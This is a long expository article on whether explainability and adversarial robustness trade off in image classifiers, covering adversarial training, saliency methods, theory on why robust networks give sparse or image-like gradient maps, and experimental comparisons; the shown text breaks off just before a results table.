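# The Explainability-Robustness Trade-off in AI and How It Depends on Architecture, Training and Domain

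## What is meant by a trade-off between explainability and robustness?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "panda". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. People who rely on a classifier usually want explainability, meaning that they can find out why it answered "panda", and robustness, meaning that it still answers "panda" when someone alters the photograph in a way no person would notice.

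Researchers disagree about whether explainability and robustness conflict. The survey *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) reports positive connections between the two. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) goes further and treats robustness as a by-product of interpretability, arguing that people decide using features they understand and that tiny disturbances do not fool them. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, lists ways that each can harm the other. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "explainability" and "robustness" each cover several properties that can change independently.

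### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error. They found that a hardly perceptible change was enough to cause a misclassification. The same change could also fool a different network trained on a different part of the data. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates the effect with an image of a panda that a network labels a wombat after almost invisible noise is added.

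Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks. A linear score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the score. An attacker can exploit this quickly by computing the gradient of the loss and moving every pixel one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel changes. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back within a permitted distance of the original.

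That permitted distance is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The two most common measures, or norms, are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value in the image, and ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over 0.5, while changing a single value by half its range stays within the ℓ2 budget but far exceeds 8/255.

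Adversarial training is the main defence. The procedure trains a model on the worst small changes to each example, so that the model learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed its goal as a minimum taken over a maximum. For n training examples it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

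The inner maximisation in the formula is an attack. For each training example xᵢ with correct label yᵢ, it finds the change δᵢ that makes the loss L largest, among all changes whose size in the chosen norm is at most ε (for instance, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255). The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked examples. It chooses the parameters θ that make the average of these worst losses over all n examples as small as possible.

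Here, robust models are those trained so that their predictions resist small changes to their inputs, and ordinary models are those trained only on unaltered data. Robust accuracy is accuracy under attack. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% accuracy under a standard set of four attacks and 93.6% on unaltered images.

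### What counts as an explanation

Much of the literature on robustness and explainability concerns attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. For an image, the scores can be drawn as a saliency map, a picture of the pixels that mattered. The simplest map uses the plain gradient, which measures how fast the score for a class changes with each pixel of the given image. In a linear model, a pixel's weight shows its importance, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient to extend this idea to deep networks. An attacker computes nearly the same quantity, and *Interpretable Deep Learning* suggests that adversarial examples and gradient-based explanations are connected because both depend on the gradient.

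The plain gradient can miss a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the variable gets no credit for an output it entirely produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way:

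$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here x′ is the baseline, F is the model's output and α marks the position along the line. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. In the flat-topped example, the variable gets a score of 1, which is the entire change in output.

Grad-CAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), works deeper in the network. It weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which still contain information about position, by their influence on a chosen class. This produces a coarse heat map. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights only the cat. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It queries the model on many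 altered versions of one input and fits a simple weighted sum of features that approximates the model's answers near that input. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average one.

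A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have received a different decision. For example, a loan applicant might be told that the bank's model would have approved the loan if they had 2,000 more in savings. This also counts as recourse because it tells the applicant what to change. Adversarial examples also fit the definition of a counterfactual, but the change in a useful counterfactual means something to the person who receives it.

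Other researchers would replace black-box models rather than explain them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models that are interpretable by design, meaning that their form is restricted so that a person can follow them. One of her examples predicts re-arrest from three rules about age and past crimes, and matches the accuracy of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that American courts use. Concept bottleneck models apply the idea to harder inputs. They first predict human-named concepts, such as "striped wing", and then decide from those concepts alone.

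The remaining sense of explainability concerns a network's internals. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as trying to find out what the different parts of a network do. Single neurons are often poor units for this work. In their 2013 paper on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues also reported that individual high-level neurons carried no more meaning than random combinations of them. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that features share neurons and interfere with one another.

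A study that finds explanations "better" or "worse" under robust training has to specify which of these it examined and how it measured them. People most often care about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model actually used. Faithfulness is hard to check because, as Schuster and Boge point out, there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against. Rudin shows how misleading a plausible explanation can be with an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog. A common test removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may drop merely because the damaged image resembles nothing in the training data. This problem is more serious when the test is used to compare a robust model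 with an ordinary one, since the two may react differently to damaged images regardless of how good their explanations are.

### Which robustness?

Adversarial training aims to make a model's predictions robust to attack. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey that summarises 380 papers, distinguishes this kind of robustness from natural robustness, the ability to cope with changes that no one designed, such as camera noise in poor light. Such changes cause distribution shift, which means that the model receives data distributed differently from its training data. An attacker looks for the most harmful change within a small size limit. Shifted data may differ from the training data by much more, but not in a direction chosen to do harm, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other.

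Explanations, like predictions, can be robust or fragile. Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) tests a phishing website detector with two kinds of attack, one meant to change the predicted label and the other meant to change the explanation while preserving the label. For the second kind, the study measures the cosine similarity between the old and new explanations, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.

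Schuster and Boge also distinguish between one method giving consistent explanations of related cases and several methods agreeing with one another. They hold that the consistency of each method has to come first, because methods can agree and all be wrong. Stability is also insufficient on its own, since a procedure that drew the same map for every photograph would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Greater stability therefore improves explainability only if the explanations remain faithful.

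### What makes something a trade-off

In the strict sense, a trade-off is a limit on which models are possible. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, compares the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one available with the set of models that satisfy some further demand, such as being interpretable. If the sets overlap, some model meets the demand with almost no loss of accuracy, so a real trade-off exists only when they do not overlap. Because models of similar accuracy can differ greatly in other respects, Fazelpour warns against assuming in advance that such a demand must reduce accuracy.

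The same reasoning applies to two qualities that come in degrees. A chart could plot every model that anyone could build for a task, with robustness on one axis and quality of explanation on the other. The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of these points, made up of the models that no other model beats on one axis while at least equalling them on the other. If the frontier slopes, one quality can rise along it only when the other falls, but below the frontier both can improve.

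A single experiment seldom reveals the frontier. If a laboratory trains a network adversarially and finds its saliency maps less faithful than before, it has located two points on the chart, but the loss of faithfulness may be a side effect of that training method. Research on robustness and accuracy shows how easily a method's limits can be confused with the frontier. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a model's errors under attack into those on inputs it gets wrong even without an attack and those on inputs it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across it. The paper's training method, TRADES, lets a developer reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other. Adjusting that balance shows which combinations TRADES can reach, but other methods may reach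 better ones. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images compared with standard adversarial training, so part of the earlier loss in accuracy came from the training method.

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is a true frontier in at least one case. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task with one strong feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it. A classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99% accurate, because their noise cancels out. If an attacker shifts every feature by twice the weak features' average lean towards the label, the weak features point the wrong way and the same classifier's accuracy falls below 1%. The paper proves that any classifier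 with an error of at most δ on unaltered data has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More data or better training cannot raise this limit. Whether photographs resemble the artificial task is an empirical question, on which the paper offers supporting experiments with handwritten digits.

That theorem by Tsipras and colleagues is about accuracy and does not carry over to explanations. Their paper also found that what robust models learn tends to agree better with human perception, which would mean that robustness improves explanations while reducing accuracy. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) also found a trade-off within adversarial training, but between test accuracy and the interpretability of gradients.

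Whether accuracy and interpretability conflict is a separate dispute. Rudin calls it a myth that they must. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the models and correcting the data brought larger gains. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a small difference in favor of a black-box model, which scored 0.917 on AUC against 0.900 for an interpretable one. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Neither result bears directly on robustness, since a model that a person can understand may still be easy to attack.

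### The absolute claim and the contextual claim

The absolute claim is that robustness past some level requires worse explanations, whatever the architecture, training method, field and kind of explanation. An equally absolute claim, of harmony, is that robustness always improves explanations. The contextual claim is that the size of the effect, and possibly its direction, depends on those four factors.

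Contrasting results from different laboratories cannot by themselves show what the trade-off depends on, because two studies usually differ in several respects at once. Better evidence comes from varying one factor alone and checking whether the effect changes in size or sign. For example, the ranking of two models can reverse when a study tests the faithfulness of their explanation maps instead of asking people which map looks better. A change of sign is stronger evidence against a universal trade-off than a change of size, because a universal trade-off could still be larger in some settings than in others.

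The relationship between robustness and accuracy is again a useful example. Tsipras and colleagues varied only the amount of training data, and the effect of adversarial training changed direction. It raised accuracy on unaltered images when there were few examples, most clearly for handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were more. Bunzel's comparison is closer to a change in size. At the same norm and budget, robust models lost an average of 7.9 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, relative to ordinary models of exactly the same architecture. This evidence is less controlled, because the sets of models differed between the two datasets, as did their training methods.

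Controlled comparisons of explainability and robustness were long scarce. Tocchetti and colleagues found few studies of how robust training affects the features a model uses, and in those few the relation appeared complicated. In one exploratory benchmark, no model was consistently best at both handling unfamiliar data and relying on the features people would expect.

In a 2025 position paper, Cresswell examines every pair of five goals of trustworthy AI (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty), looking in both directions for cases where pursuing one damages the other. Whether pursuing robustness harms explainability depends on the data. Adversarial training changes what a model learns, and for images the resulting features are often easier for people to interpret. In other kinds of data, robust features don't match patterns that people perceive,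 and Cresswell writes that adversarial training can then produce unexplainable behaviour and less faithful explanations. In the opposite direction, Cresswell notes that small changes to an input can alter an explanation without changing the prediction, and that attackers can make methods such as LIME produce unfaithful explanations. These examples concern the robustness of explanations, whereas the first direction concerns the robustness of predictions, so they do not show that making a model explainable leaves its predictions easier to attack.

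Cresswell also says that he deliberately chose negative interactions, to manage risk, and that positive ones exist. His list therefore shows that harms occur, but not how often they outweigh the benefits. He leaves open whether any of the harms are unavoidable, and asks theorists for impossibility results showing where two goals cannot be reconciled. His remark about images and other data is a claim about context, but switching from photographs to loan records, for example, also changes the architecture, what counts as a "small" change and the usual kind of explanation.

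## Why does adversarial training change what a saliency map shows?

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues trained networks to resist adversarial attacks and plotted their loss gradients as images, only rescaling and clipping the values. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed the edges of the digit or animal in the image. The team also attacked both kinds of network, allowing much larger perturbations than in training. The attacked images for ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, but those for robust networks could often pass for members of another class.

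The adversarial training objective has no term for readable gradients, and Tsipras and colleagues called them an unexpected benefit. They suggested that because people ignore tiny changes to pixels, a network trained to ignore them too will respond to images more as people do.

A clean saliency map is weak evidence of what a network uses, so Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, added tests that do not depend on maps. They first drew maps with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. The maps of robust networks were sparser, with fewer high-scoring pixels, and those pixels lay mainly on the contours of objects. Zhang and Zhu then altered test photographs that each network had classified correctly and measured the share it still classified correctly. When they removed fine detail, an ordinary network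 still classified 15.8% correctly and a robust one 71.1%. When they removed everything except fine detail, the ordinary network classified 16.5% correctly and the robust one 3.6%. Cutting photographs into squares and shuffling them, which destroys shapes but preserves textures, also hurt robust networks more in most tests.

Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images, but this did not explain their reliance on overall shape. Zhang and Zhu compared them with an ordinary network that had similar accuracy because it fitted its training data poorly, and it still recognized only 14.5% of the images once fine detail was removed. The kind of attack used in training also mattered. A network trained against small spatial distortions, rather than changes to pixel values, resisted pixel attacks no better than an ordinary network, and its maps looked quite different from those of the other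 robust networks.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put a number on the effect. Their measure, alignment, is large when the map resembles the image:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\,x\cdot g(x)\,|}{\|g(x)\|_2}$$

One study measured the alignment between an image x and g(x), the gradient of the winning class's score. It trained 16 networks on MNIST and several on ImageNet, making them robust with a penalty on large gradients instead of adversarial training. For 1,000 images per network, it estimated the distance to the nearest misclassified image. Networks with a larger median distance also had a larger median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment levelled off. Within a single network, distance and alignment were closely correlated across MNIST images but showed no visible correlation across ImageNet images.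 On photographs, then, more robust networks have clearer maps on average, but a prediction that is hard to overturn does not necessarily come with a clear map.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra show how the attack shapes the map. The classifier computes a score w·x + b and answers +1 or −1 according to its sign. If the correct label is y, also +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right, and training adjusts w and b to make it large. The gradient of the score with respect to x is w, so the saliency map consists of the weights and is the same for every input.

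An attacker adds a change δ to lower the margin. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can move every feature by ε, and the most harmful choice moves each one against the sign of its weight. Feature i then costs the margin ε|wᵢ|. Under an ℓ2 budget, the most harmful change of length ε points straight along the weight vector, and it costs ε times that vector's length. The worst-case margins are

$$\text{under }\ell_\infty:\;\; y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 \qquad\qquad \text{under }\ell_2:\;\; y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_2$$

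where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In general, the norm that limits the attack determines a second norm, called its dual, which measures the damage. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

This example compares two sets of weights that give the same margin before the attack for an input x = (2, 1), with y = 1, b = 0 and ε = 0.5.

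| Weights | Margin without attack | Margin under ℓ∞ attack | Margin under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 2 | 1.4 | about 1.55 |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks favors the sparse weights (1, 0), because each unit of weight adds ε to the penalty whichever feature it is on, and a unit on the largest feature contributes most to the output. Training against ℓ2 attacks favors weights spread across both features, because the penalty depends on the length of the weight vector, and adding a small weight beside a large one barely increases that length.

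The spread weights are also exactly 0.4 times the input. Of all weights that give this input a margin of 2, they lose the least margin to an ℓ2 attack, so the best map under ℓ2 is a faint copy of the image. Etmann and colleagues' alignment is also higher for the spread weights. For a linear classifier with b = 0, it equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary, which is 2 for the sparse weights and about 2.24 for the spread ones. The ℓ2 norm therefore favours maps that resemble the input, while the ℓ∞ norm favours sparse maps.

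Real training has to find one set of weights for many examples. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calculates how an average step of ℓ∞ adversarial training changes a linear model's weights. The paper first shifts each feature so that its averages in the two classes are equally far from zero, then defines the feature's strength as the average of the feature times the label y. If a group of features is independent of the rest within each class, and its weights mostly have the right sign, the step shrinks those weights whenever ε exceeds the features' average strength, and shrinks them faster the larger the excess. Ordinary training has no such cut-off. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated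 with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a certain threshold.

### From linear models to networks

In a deep network, the weights are no longer the saliency map, because the gradient combines the weights of all the layers and differs from image to image. Chalasani and colleagues tested whether the effect still occurs by comparing ℓ∞ adversarial training with ordinary training plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, a standard way to make weights sparse. They measured the sparsity of Integrated Gradients maps with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer features hold most of the score. The table gives the increase in the index over ordinary training and, in brackets, the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

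| Data | Model | ℓ∞ adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | deep network | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | deep network | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | deep network | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |
| Mushroom (table) | linear | 0.06 (2.5) | 0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase (table) | linear | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.1) |

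In the linear models, the penalty does nearly as well as adversarial training, as expected when the weights and the map are the same. It does far less in the deep networks, probably because adversarial training acts on the gradient itself. Close to an image, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient at that point, so a small ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. Training on attacked images therefore works much like penalizing that norm separately for each image. This approximation is less accurate when the network is less linear near the image. Etmann and colleagues also cited nonlinearity to explain why robustness and alignment diverged on individual photographs.

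Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for nonlinear networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Their networks separate two classes and have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Training minimises the sum of three terms: the usual loss, ε times a measure of how far a change within the budget can push the output in the wrong direction, and λ times weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights.

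The theorem describes the limit in which the number of training examples and the number of hidden units grow without bound while ε and λ shrink to zero, with λ/ε approaching a fixed positive number α. The budget must not shrink too fast. With as many hidden units as examples, n of each, ε = n^(−1/3) is slow enough. Some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a function f that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all functions that do, the smallest value of

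$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,p(x)\,dx\;+\;\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here p is the density of the inputs, and [f]_𝓑 is the smallest weight decay penalty an infinitely wide network can have while representing f. The first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which favours sparse maps just as ‖w‖₁ does in the linear case. For an ℓ2 attacker, the term uses the ℓ2 norm instead, which does not favour sparse maps.

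Lunk and colleagues illustrate the choice with points in a plane. Inside a central square, the labels are random, so no boundary there is better than another. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary through the square. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced one with segments parallel to the axes, so the gradient at each point involved mainly one coordinate. Training against ℓ2 attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary.

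The proof's conditions are far from those of a working image classifier. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and two classes, and it assumes that training gets very close to the true minimum. Its objective matches standard adversarial training only for particular loss functions, although the two gave similar results in the paper's experiments with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The theorem also applies only to the choice among equally good functions. Cross-entropy is strictly convex, so under the theorem's assumptions it has a single best function. Any sparsity in networks trained with it must therefore arise while ε is still above zero, where the evidence is experimental.

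Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds at each ℓ∞ perturbation budget. They also examined ready-made ResNet50 models for ImageNet. In both cases, larger budgets gave gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and more values close to zero. Even small budgets that reduced accuracy only slightly gave sparser maps than those of ordinary networks.

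A count of values near zero would also rise if training merely shrank every gradient by the same factor. The paper therefore reports Hoyer sparsity as well, which ignores overall scale:

$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

The Hoyer sparsity of a gradient is 1 when only one entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same size. For example, the weights (1, 0) score 1 and the weights (0.8, 0.4) score about 0.18. Hoyer sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ budget used in training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, changing weight decay alone barely affected it. Training against ℓ2 attacks left it flat or slightly lower, even though the networks became more robust. In networks with one hidden layer that told frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, and 0.20 after ℓ∞ training.

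The ℓ2 result is the most informative because ℓ2 training also makes networks resistant to attack but did not make their maps sparse, so robustness alone does not produce sparsity. Sparsity here is approximate, since very few gradient values in the ImageNet networks are exactly zero. A sparse map also does not show that its label is right. For a photograph of a hummingbird, the robust networks' maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were also sparser and more structured than the ordinary network's. The mathematics does not address whether sparse maps serve people better.

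### Patterns that people cannot see

The choice of norm explains why the map is sparse, but not why the remaining pixels follow outlines. Readable gradients also appear in networks that were never trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over many copies of the input with random noise added. When they adjusted an image to raise the score of a chosen class, an ordinary network produced a grainy version of the original, while the smoothed network produced an image that resembled the class.

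Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation based on the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label y, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Useful features that fail this second test are non-robust. They help the model on unaltered data, but an attacker can use them to mislead it.

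A small example shows why such features fill an ordinary network's map with noise. Suppose one feature averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both follow bell curves, either one alone is enough to identify the class about 84% of the time. If they are also independent, the best linear classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. The faint feature therefore dominates the map, because a tiny change in it is as informative as a large change in the other. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can reverse the faint feature's class averages while barely changing the strong feature's.

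For two bell-shaped classes like these, Ilyas and colleagues proved that ℓ2 training makes the model act as though the features varied more than they do. Adding 1 to both variances roughly approximates their formula and changes the weights to 0.5 and about 0.1, so the strong feature now dominates the map. They also proved that, in the worst case, the robust gradient aligns better with the line between the two class averages than the ordinary gradient does.

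To check whether photographs contain non-robust features, the team altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every image in the new training set looked mislabelled. When the new classes were random, a network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so visible features were consistently associated with the wrong class. The network still reached 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%. The small alterations must therefore have carried patterns that also predict the labels of real images.

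Whether non-robust features are really useful is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the claim and notes that the datasets behind it rest on features extracted from supervised models, those trained on labelled examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples exploit no useful pattern. The argument about saliency maps, though, only requires that ordinary networks rely on non-robust features. A faithful map of such a network has to include them and will look noisy, and a method that tidies the map hides something the network used. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as models depend on these features. Adversarial training avoids this conflict by changing the network, which loses whatever accuracy the discarded features provided.

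In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) start from the fact that natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible grids of pixels. A change along the surface turns a photograph into another plausible photograph, while most random changes add static and lead off it. A small change to an image alters a network's output by roughly the gradient multiplied by that change. If changes leading off the surface don't affect the output, the gradient therefore lies along the surface, and the saliency map looks like part of an image instead of static. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for small amounts of noise, a network is robust to changes off the surface exactly when its gradient lies along it.

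Common robust training methods penalise sensitivity equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that these methods still suppress sensitivity off the surface of real images first, because it does nothing for accuracy on those images, whereas a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell classes apart. They tested this on ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10, using a second network to estimate the surface. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. As the strength of robust training increased, off-surface sensitivity fell steadily while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. At still higher strengths, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

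The readability of the maps followed the same course. The team compared the gradients with a benchmark from a diffusion model, an image generator that can be used to compute how to change a picture to make it more typical. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. This pattern held on CIFAR-10 for gradient penalties, smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training, and the decline also appeared on reduced ImageNet photographs. Extra robustness can therefore improve or worsen a map, depending on how robust the network already is. However, the benchmark measures resemblance to natural images, and a map could resemble one without being faithful.

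The two accounts differ on what robust training removes. The patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues predict labels on real images, so removing them lowers accuracy, whereas off-surface sensitivity has no predictive value on those images and can be removed without lowering accuracy. Zhang and Zhu's CIFAR-10 networks are consistent with both kinds of loss. Their accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, but to 86.3% at 8/255.

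### When the useful features are not visible

All of these explanations fit photographs, so a better test is data whose useful features mean nothing to the eye. The argument from norms doesn't depend on human sight, so it implies that ℓ∞ training will give sparse maps for any kind of data and that ℓ2 training will not. Chalasani and colleagues' results on the Mushroom and Spambase tables support the ℓ∞ prediction. Whether a feature survives depends on its strength relative to ε, and therefore on its unit of measurement. If a table records a length in millimetres instead of metres, the feature's strength grows a thousandfold, and training with the same ε may no longer remove it. The map will be sparse, but the argument doesn't ensure that a person would find the remaining features meaningful.

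The account of Ilyas and colleagues is less hopeful. Robust training makes image maps readable because the small pixel changes it guards against happen to be ones people overlook. In data without such a match, it still removes features that are fragile under the chosen norm, but those features are no more likely than others to be obscure to people. The model could lose accuracy without becoming easier to understand. Ilyas and colleagues therefore say that making models both robust and interpretable will require building human priors into their training.

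According to Srinivas and colleagues, the outcome depends on how much of the input is irrelevant to the label. They divide an image into signal, which carries information about the label, and distractor, such as an unrelated background behind a cat or dog. They proved that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely in the signal. They also tested networks on handwritten digits with a letter "A" added as a distractor. A robust network was far less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this gap was much wider than in an ordinary network. If every feature carries some signal, however, even the best classifier's map highlights everything, and they say we cannot expect such a map to be interpretable.

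On such data, the first and last of these forecasts would conflict, because an ℓ∞-trained model should have a sparse map while the best possible classifier has a dense one. A sparse map could then be faithful to the robust model and still mislead anyone who read it as a list of what matters in the data, because training would have removed informative features from the model. The proofs cannot settle how often this happens, since they rest on different assumptions about the data. Lunk and colleagues assume that inputs occur throughout the space, while Srinivas and colleagues assume that they lie on a thin surface within it.

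## How much depends on the training method?

An experiment can isolate the effect of training by keeping the architecture and data fixed. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) did this in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* with three image datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. On each dataset, they trained one network normally, a second with ℓ∞ adversarial training, and a third with the same adversarial training plus a small block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. They then computed saliency maps with the plain gradient and with Integrated Gradients for 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

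They measured sparsity with the Gini index. With the absolute scores of the d pixels sorted from smallest to largest, the index is

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|\phi|_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

where |φ|₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest score. A map of four pixels gets 0 if all the scores are equal, 0.5 if two pixels share the whole total equally, and 0.75 if one pixel has everything. With thousands of pixels the maximum is close to 1.

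The study measured explanation stability in two ways. On the input side, it added random noise to an image, kept the cases in which the predicted class stayed the same, and compared the two maps with an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. On the output side, it used relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output:

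$$\text{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;c\right)}$$

Here φ is the map, z is the list of class scores (logits), and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The maximum runs over inputs x′ near x that get the same predicted class. A higher ROS means less stable explanations, despite the name.

The study measured faithfulness with ROAD, a version of the pixel-removal test that fills each gap with a noisy estimate based on the neighbouring pixels, so that the image still looks roughly like the training data. A map counts as more faithful if accuracy falls further on average. The table gives the results for plain-gradient maps and each network's accuracy on unaltered images and under projected gradient descent (PGD) attack.

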